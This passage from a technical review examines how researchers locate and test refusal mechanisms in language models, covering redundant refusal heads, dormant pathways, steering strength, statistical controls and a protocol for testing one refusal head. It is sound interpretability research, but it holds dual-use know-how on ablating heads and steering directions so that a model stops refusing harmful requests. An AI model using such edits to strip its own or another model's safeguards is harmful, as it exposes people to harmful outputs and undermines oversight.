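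Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace. Their results show that refusal has many sufficient causes, but not that the two sets of rows back each other up. If the sets did, zeroing one would have changed little, because the other would have kept the model complying. Suppose instead that a model answers only when at least eight of ten equal components push it towards answering. Zeroing any three makes it refuse, and two such sets of three can have no members in common, yet no component compensates for another.

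The edits also increased refusals of harmless test requests that sound harmful, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. In the hate and crime versions, they reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 points. Part of what the two sets share may be a general push towards caution.

Developers can also build redundancy into a model. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes training that spreads refusal over several groups of neurons. After the experimenters removed the dominant refusal neurons from Qwen2.5-7B, a new search found different ones in other layers, and the model could still refuse after two rounds of removal. A single search of a model trained this way could therefore return a convincing list of refusal neurons but miss the backups that would keep the model refusing if those neurons were removed.

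## Unnatural internal states and dormant pathways

Backups can hide a component that matters, but the opposite error is also possible. Intervening on a component can produce the expected change in output even if the component has no effect on any ordinary prompt. This can happen when the intervention puts the model into a state that no prompt produces, and that state changes the output through a dormant pathway, which natural inputs never use.

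### How a swap can open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher swaps the size of an activation along one direction, as DAS does. Two coordinates are enough to see it. Let $h_1$ be 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, but suppose later layers never use it. Let $h_2$ be 0 on every prompt, but suppose later layers would respond if it changed, so that this part of the network contributes

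$$\text{refusal score} = 2h_2$$

The base is a harmless prompt with activation (0, 0), and the source is a harmful one with activation (1, 0). Along the diagonal $\hat{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the source has size $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the base has size 0, so the swap gives

$$h' = (0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\hat{v} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Contribution to refusal |
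|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The diagonal differs between the two prompts only because of $h_1$, and it affects the output only because of $h_2$. An experimenter who tested only the diagonal would report a refusal direction in a part of the network that never contributes to refusal.

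Swapping along the opposite diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (0.5, −0.5) and a contribution of −1, so another possible reading of the same numbers is that this part of the network holds two refusal signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in many layers. They also found directions that worked after they had replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't hold signals that the model learned.

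They tested the idea in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the names, first among the neurons of one MLP layer and then in the residual stream just after it. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't affect anything later. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Anything above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

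| What the researchers swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, "unused" means unused by the three heads that copy the name. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't itself affect later layers, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

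Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in most MLP layers between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything the model passes forward at a token position has to go through it. The refusal directions Arditi and colleagues found are in the residual stream, so those directions are less likely to be misleading in this way.

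### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry will be common, since there is no reason for natural activations to avoid every direction that later layers don't use. But they see the geometry as a fact about how networks represent things, and think a method that reveals it has found something real.

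They also argue that removing the unused part is a bad test, because it can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Their example is a network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, in which an input $x$ produces three hidden values and an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Here $h_3$ clearly carries the signal. Replacing its value in a run on input 1 with its value from a run on input 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output doesn't use, the same swap raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

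But removing part of a direction also shortens it, and the 20% comes from swapping along the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the vector spans, which is the same as restoring its length to 1. This multiplies the effect by five, so the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that restoring the length would make the result worse. Wu and colleagues' counterexample therefore fails, but the test still doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. The misleading diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5 under the corrected procedure, because the output uses only one combination of the three values and both directions reduce to it.

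Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2, swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a score based on logits can fall by half without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three shifts of this size would together change the answer. In a further experiment, on factual recall, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that it may have learned only to return the source's answer.

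Both sides agree that this MLP layer has little to do with the order of the names, but they disagree about what a successful swap there would establish. A dormant pathway counts against the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not against the weaker claim that the direction can change the output.

### When leaving the natural distribution matters

Unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. A patch that takes its first coordinate from (1, 0) and its second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

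Grant and colleagues also measured this problem in three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. They don't conclude that results from these methods are wrong, because some departures from the natural distribution are harmless.

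The simplest harmless change is one that doesn't affect the next step's output. If a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, however unnatural $h + v$ is. A patch is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the patch gets that sign right, even if it gives the coordinate a size that never occurs alongside the rest of the activation.

A harmful case can arise from adding a difference between averages, which is also how Arditi and colleagues make a model refuse. Grant and colleagues give an example with two unnamed classes, which can stand for refusing and answering. Three units read a four-number activation, and the model refuses if their sum is above zero:

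$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

There are two natural activations of each kind, and the difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural refusal (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural refusal (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
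| Natural answer (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural answer (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference makes the model refuse in both cases. In one, the refusal comes entirely from $u_3$, a unit that is off in every natural refusal. In the other, it comes from $u_1$, which also contributes to natural refusals. The same vector can therefore cause refusal through a natural mechanism on one prompt and an unnatural one on another, and the refusal rate would not distinguish them.

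Moving the first altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural refusals gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where $u_3$ is off and the refusal disappears. This point is the average of the two natural refusals, so averaging activations that each lead to refusal can produce one that does not.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context must normally exceed 1 to trigger a third kind of output, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. A test on prompts where the signal is weak would not reveal this change.

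Grant and colleagues' partial remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while DAS is learning. For each swap they find natural inputs that already have the combination of values the swap is meant to produce, and average their activations to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}})$$

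If a swap on the question about scammers sets Defensive to false in the rule about harmful and defensive requests, the target would be the average activation on requests that really are harmful and not defensive.

With a small weight on this penalty, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy on the price task in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the swapped activations came closer to natural ones. In a small synthetic network, a version of the penalty restricted to the causal dimensions cut the measured distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Alignments learned this way also transferred better to classes left out of training. But the penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and even a small departure can activate a dormant pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

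### Planting pathways on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason, so nobody can check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding their own dormant pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

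The planted-pathway experiments used two tasks, neither of which involved refusal. In one, the model chose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose between "he" and "she" after an opening such as "The king from Paris said that". Each task is a choice between two tokens, so the sign of the logit difference (LD) shows which token the model gives the higher probability.

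Each configuration had 24 planted units in a layer after the intervention. A unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ to that layer's MLP along a direction $u$:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u^\top \tilde{x}(x) - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} u^\top \tilde{x}(x) + \delta$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all test prompts and $\delta$ is a small positive margin, so the threshold $b$ is higher than any value a test prompt produces. The unit therefore stays off on these prompts, and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes the layer's input past the threshold turns the unit on. Half of the units were set up to push towards the answer an experimenter would expect, or in a random direction if their input carried no information about the answer.

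Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in how the planted units reach the output:

- **Silent** units write to the output directly.
- **Hijack** units drive an existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed** units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** units spread it over 128 neurons, and a limit keeps each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

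Each intervention was labeled by running it again with the planted units switched off. If it had produced the expected answer the first time but no longer did, its success had depended on the planted units, which were the wrong mechanism.

### Distance fails, and a downstream test works better

The distance between an altered activation and natural ones is a poor guide to whether a successful intervention relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Successes that used a planted pathway were therefore usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance did better (0.53 to 0.84) at identifying reliance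 on planted pathways among all interventions, including failed ones, but an experimenter needs to know which successes to trust.

Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every such neuron to its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The result is the Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC):

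$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\Pi})\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\,|\text{LD}(x)|}$$

$\text{LD}_{\Pi}$ is the logit difference with the neurons clamped. Suppose the logit difference in favor of the model's answer is typically 4, but is 3 after an intervention and −1 once the neurons are also clamped. Clamping lowers it by 4, so the HPC is 4/4 = 1, which means that unnatural activity contributed as much as the entire logit difference in a typical natural decision. A change that doesn't affect later layers scores zero.

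The table gives the range of AUCs over the four models and both tasks, for successful interventions only:

| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| HPC after moving later activity towards natural combinations | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

The scores in the middle column make HPC look better than it is, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. They treat these three families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. On the in-range family, ordinary clamping scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The third version first moves each later layer's activity towards nearby natural examples, which raised the score to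 between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. Nothing they tried was reliably better than chance on pronouns in Qwen.

HPC also can't detect a pathway that runs through attention or another token position, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the final token. Later components may compensate for the clamping, as they do for an ablation, and the score would then be wrong.

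### Trained interventions find the planted pathways

Nothing in the DAS training objective depends on how the right output comes about. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models containing silent, hijack or distributed pathways, and counted the successes in which planted units supplied more than half of the margin:

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90% to 95% | 0.2% to 7% |
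| Pythia-1.4B | 81% to 91% | 17% to 26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86% to 97% | 46% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 100% | 47% to 76% |

For pronouns, a high interchange intervention accuracy would therefore have been almost no evidence of how the model normally chooses. The exact shares depend on the strength of the pathways, which Liu and Chen made strong. Exceeding a unit's threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3. A real model may have no such pathways.

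They also kept DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most. Without the main signal, a sound search should mostly fail. On pronouns, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and planted pathways dominated 76% to 100% of those successes.

Liu and Chen tried penalizing unnatural downstream activity only in GPT-2, where it helped. On pronouns, the penalty cut the share of unrestricted DAS's successes that depended on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while overall success fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining pronoun successes still depended on the three visible families.

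### How often it happens in unmodified models

When Liu and Chen ran the same clamping test on models without planted pathways, few successful interventions had an HPC above 1. For whole-activation patches, added average differences and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. The restricted search in Pythia-6.9B succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when they excluded only one main dimension and the known direction, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded dimensions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

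Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns had an HPC above 1. All of these came from interventions at the final token that drove ordinary neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because the label can't be confirmed without a planted pathway.

Unmodified models could still contain many in-range cases despite the low rates. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the three visible families but at most 2.6% of those in the in-range family.

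HPC needs a choice between two answers, so applying it to refusal would mean using a refusing and a complying first token, with the usual weaknesses of first-token scores. It also needs natural runs with the same output as the intervened run. These are easy to collect for an intervention that makes a model refuse, but a well-trained model may produce hardly any for an intervention that makes it answer harmful requests. A researcher could use answers to harmless requests instead, but clamping neurons to the ranges seen in those answers might suppress a natural response to harmful subject matter.

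### How hard to push a refusal direction

The strength of an intervention also affects how unnatural the resulting state is. When Liu and Chen exaggerated the swap by up to four times, a DAS direction learned in the unmodified model could end up working through planted pathways. Researchers studying refusal also exaggerate interventions. The six refusal heads in Llama-2 caused an outright refusal only when the experimenters doubled the heads' contributions, so the partial refusal at natural strength is better evidence of what those heads normally do.

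When a researcher adds a vector of length $\alpha$ to an activation $h$, what matters is the ratio $\rho = \alpha / \lVert h \rVert$. If the two are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the new activation and the added direction is

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}}$$

This is 0.29 for a ratio of 0.3, 0.71 for a ratio of 1 and 0.99 for a ratio of 8. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so at a ratio of 8 later steps receive almost only the added direction, whatever the prompt.

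*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how much this varies between models. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. The experiment pushed three small models along their own refusal directions at the last token of the prompt. At the relevant layers, the typical length of an activation was 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in Gemma 2 2B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. A push of 300 is therefore less than a fifth the length of Qwen's activation but nearly eight times the length of Llama's. The range of usable push sizes differed accordingly, by about a factor of ten.

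The table shows how often a judge model classified a model's answer as a refusal, on questions that model had originally answered wrongly. Without a push, the rate was 0% in all three models.

| Model | Pushed towards refusal | Pushed away from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30% (0.9 times the activation's length) | 10% (1.2 times) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87% (6 times) | 40% (6 times) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% (8 times) | 83% (8 times) |

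Llama refused about equally often when pushed in either direction, so the size of the push must explain most of the effect. Its replies also no longer began with any of its usual refusal openings. Pushing Gemma in the opposite direction also produced refusals, and some of those replies began with stray words in French or in Cyrillic script, so its 87% may be a weaker result than it looks in the table. Pushing Gemma harder, to 25 times the activation's length, lowered the refusal rate to 57%.

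Smaller pushes had weaker effects, but their results are more believable. At 0.3 times the activation's length, a push along Gemma's refusal direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% and 7% for two random directions of the same size. In Qwen, random directions at 0.3 times the length left nearly all existing refusals in place. At 1.2 times, one of the three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, so a random push only slightly longer than the activation can end a refusal.

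The strength of the push also has to suit the outcome being measured. In Qwen, raising the push from 0.3 to 0.9 times the activation's length increased the share of replies that opened like a refusal from 50% to 97%, but complete refusals rose only from 13% to 30%. Doubling the push from there made the model's internal state less natural without raising the rate of complete refusals further. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The Llama experiment included no push shorter than the activation itself, and the study suggests repeating it at lengths of 20 to 40.

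## Controls, statistics and stated assumptions

Suppose a researcher replaces the output of one attention head and the model stops refusing. "This head causes refusal" could then mean any of the following:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This edit changes refusal | The change disappears on new prompts of the same kind |
| The model normally uses this head to refuse | The edit works only through a state that ordinary prompts never produce |
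| This head is the only mechanism for refusal | The model can still refuse without it |

Repeating the edit on enough prompts can establish that it changes refusal, but showing that the model normally uses the head also requires controls. The claim that only one mechanism exists is the hardest to support, and for refusal it is probably false in most models. For example, Joad and colleagues found that adding geometrically different directions had similar effects on refusal.

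### What each kind of evidence supports

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this hierarchy to refusal:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
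| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change refusal? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would this jailbroken prompt have led to a refusal if the activations had been different? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

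Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the level of intervention, arguing that a counterfactual also needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict when the variables are the network's own activations, because the network is then the structural model. Rerunning the prompt under greedy decoding with one value changed shows what the network would have output. Their argument is stronger for variables such as harmfulness, because nobody knows the equations that connect them to the activations. For both kinds of variable, a result on one prompt doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

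Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 scored claims, 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level than the method supports (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). This includes claims counted only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit", even where the paper later says that other circuits may exist. Without those claims, the figure is 47.0%. Language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentages are rough estimates of how often wording is loose and don't measure how many findings are wrong.

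### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experimental result to establish a particular causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper called *Position*, list the main ones for several methods. Those for patching and causal abstraction correspond to failures that other researchers have found:

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
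|---|---|---|
| Patching | Circuit completeness: the chosen components account for every causal pathway | Backups keep the behaviour going without them |
| Patching | Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits | The patch changes the output through a route that natural inputs never use |
| Patching | Metric sufficiency: the score reflects the property of interest | The first token changes but the model still refuses |
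| Causal abstraction | Alignment faithfulness: the correspondence with the high-level model holds under intervention | The network and the high-level model agree on ordinary prompts but respond differently to a swap |
| Causal abstraction | Optimisation validity: the search finds a genuine alignment | The search also succeeds on a network with random weights |

Different claims need different assumptions. Claiming only that an edit changes refusal requires a suitable score and enough prompts. Claiming that the model normally uses the edited component also requires pathway exclusivity, and claiming that nothing else produces refusal requires completeness. The list of assumptions for patching should also include the choice of replacement value, because Li and Janson showed that this choice can account for most of the damage an ablation appears to cause.

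Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three others partly did so. The remaining two, which separated validation from identification, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

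In a second audit, two human coders examined 30 papers and again found none with a section dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a validation score instead of stating assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

This evidence is weak. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers in the smaller audit deliberately and had only one person code them, so the results can't show how common the omission is. In the larger audit, coders read only abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't contain a dedicated section, so finding none in 30 papers was almost guaranteed, although Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result. The coders also agreed little better than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit does show that some influential papers leave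 important assumptions unstated.

Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, say how each could be tested or refuted, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. They acknowledge that this could become boilerplate. It would be most useful if authors reported a test that could have shown an assumption to be false.

### Several explanations of the same network

A perfect score does not always rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

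They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas give the same outputs but use different intermediate variables, so they are different explanations of how a network computes XOR.

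The count of 85 overstates the number of rival circuits, because the whole network counts as one of them and contains all the others. Removing such overlaps still wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same components, so they might have fewer rival explanations than these networks. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has made a similar count for refusal in a language model, but Yu and colleagues' separate searches of one model found largely different refusal circuits.

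### Comparing with random networks and random components

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods make similar mistakes when they find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

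Their remedy is to run the whole method on $B$ randomised networks and compare the scores with the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ from the trained network:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The p-value is the number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one, plus one, divided by the total number of randomised networks plus one. With the 20 randomised networks used in the experiments, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network must therefore score higher than all 20 to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and correcting for tests on several layers would require more randomised networks.

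In tests on BERT, an early Google language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't at any layer significantly beat probes trained on randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers.

For refusal, random networks are most useful for checking a search method such as DAS, which shouldn't find a refusal variable in an untrained network. They are less useful for checking a particular head, because an untrained network doesn't produce refusals. Shuffling labels, which Méloux and colleagues also mention, suits refusal directions better. A researcher would randomly relabel the harmful and harmless prompts, recompute the difference between the two groups' average activations, and check that adding it has little effect.

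For a single head or direction, the natural comparison is with random ones in the same trained model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear systematic effect from random directions as their strength increased, though this control used only one run. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing random directions left refusal unchanged in larger models but made the smallest model more compliant. Researchers therefore need to measure the random baseline in each model rather than assume it is zero.

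*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing selected refusal heads changed a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. The probe measures the model's activations, so this comparison doesn't establish that the model's replies changed.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared published circuits with random circuits of the same size. On all four tasks that used trained transformers, ablating the published circuit did more damage than ablating random connections outside it. When the random circuits could include connections from the published circuit, ablating the published circuit still did more damage on three of the four tasks.

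Those circuits can still include unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from a circuit for comparing years without making it less faithful to the model. The only circuits that passed all three of their strictest tests were two that programmers had built into small networks. These tests checked whether the circuit matched the full model, whether the rest of the model was useless for the task without it, and whether all its connections were necessary.

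### Confidence intervals for experiments that adapt

Researchers usually check early results, stop when the answer seems clear, and run more patches on promising components, rather than fixing the number of patches in advance. Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow under these conditions, because each check is another opportunity for a convincing result to appear by chance.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that allows for this. The researcher first states which average the experiment is meant to estimate:

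$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, such as recovery after a patch. Asiaee then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain $\theta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version after $n$ tests is

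$$\hat{\theta}_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

This method divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. At 95% confidence and 2,000 tests, the interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 for a similar interval with the sample size fixed in advance. A more complicated version gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little. In an experiment on a GPT-2 circuit with 13 heads, the more complicated version took 102 tests to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, while the simple version took 1,875.

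The method also lets a researcher sample failure-prone sources more often and still estimate the original $\theta$. Suppose $\Pi$ chooses equally among ten source prompts, and one of them keeps producing failures. The researcher starts drawing that source 40% of the time and each of the others 6.7% of the time. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies each result by its intended probability divided by its actual probability before averaging. Results from the oversampled source get a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the rest get 1.5.

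Testing many components requires a further correction. If none of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat affected refusal, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 51 false positives on average. Asiaee's simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of components tested.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. In an image classifier, Asiaee kept half of one layer's units and compared the reduced network with the original under random swaps. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%, so these figures are hard to interpret without the swap rate.

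Asiaee's recovery score can also mislead when testing whether a head has any effect at all, because it counts negative values as zero. A head whose patches give +0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half gets an average of 0.1 rather than 0. Comparing its score with those of random heads on the same prompts would help reveal this problem. Asiaee also acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not identification. If a patch works through a dormant pathway, more tests will only measure that pathway's effect more precisely.

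### Testing one refusal head

Suppose a search with Generative Causal Mediation, which scores whole replies, has identified one of the 32 attention heads in a layer. A researcher wants to know whether the model normally uses this head to refuse harmful requests. Each test below rules out a different alternative explanation.

1. Build prompt pairs that differ only in harm, such as a request to get into a stranger's bank account and one to get into the user's own. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, give a useful model. They made small edits that turned each request a model should refuse into one it should answer, and kept 213 matched sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. Matching excludes the explanation that the head carries the topic and not the harm. Keeping only clear cases means the result may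 not extend to borderline requests.

2. Replace the head's output with its value from the matched prompt at the same token position. This excludes damage from an arbitrary value such as zero. A matched value can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the run, so the researcher should also use downstream clamping to look for dormant pathways.

3. Patch in both directions. If inserting the harmful value produces a coherent refusal of a harmless request, general damage is an unlikely explanation. If inserting the harmless value stops refusals of harmful requests, the head isn't merely able to trigger refusal but is also needed for some ordinary refusals.

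4. Patch random heads from the same layers. Here the researcher can test all 31 other heads in the layer, and if the chosen head has the largest effect, the formula for random networks gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. This excludes the explanation that patching any head at that depth would work equally well. The comparison needs new prompts, because the search chose the head for its large effect on the old ones. It is fairer if the patches also change the other heads' outputs by a similar amount.

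5. Vary the strength from no change to full replacement and slightly beyond. An effect that appears only beyond full replacement probably comes from an unnatural state. *EmoRSS* (2026) shows how to report such a test for a refusal subspace, with a range of strengths in both directions, 95% confidence intervals and random subspaces for comparison.

6. Score complete replies with a harm judge and a refusal detector, and test an unrelated ability. This excludes the explanations that the model has only dropped a stock phrase or can no longer write properly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) limits how many heads it ablates when generating replies, because ablating many can make the text collapse. Unfinished replies need a separate count, because a harm score of zero, which Yamaguchi and colleagues gave them, makes them look like refusals.

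7. Ablate the head together with candidate backups, which the researcher could find with Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation. This tests whether a small effect from the head alone means that it is unimportant or that other heads compensate. The researcher should also ablate the backups alone and random groups of the same size.

8. Repeat the tests on held-out prompts, including kinds of harm that played no part in the search. This excludes a lucky choice of head and an effect confined to one kind of request. The researcher should fix the number of prompts in advance or use a confidence sequence.

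Suppose that the held-out prompts give these results, with every replacement value coming from the matched harmless prompt:

| Heads replaced | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| The chosen head | 70% |
| The most influential of the other 31 heads | 93% |
| The backups | 90% |
| The chosen head and the backups | 15% |

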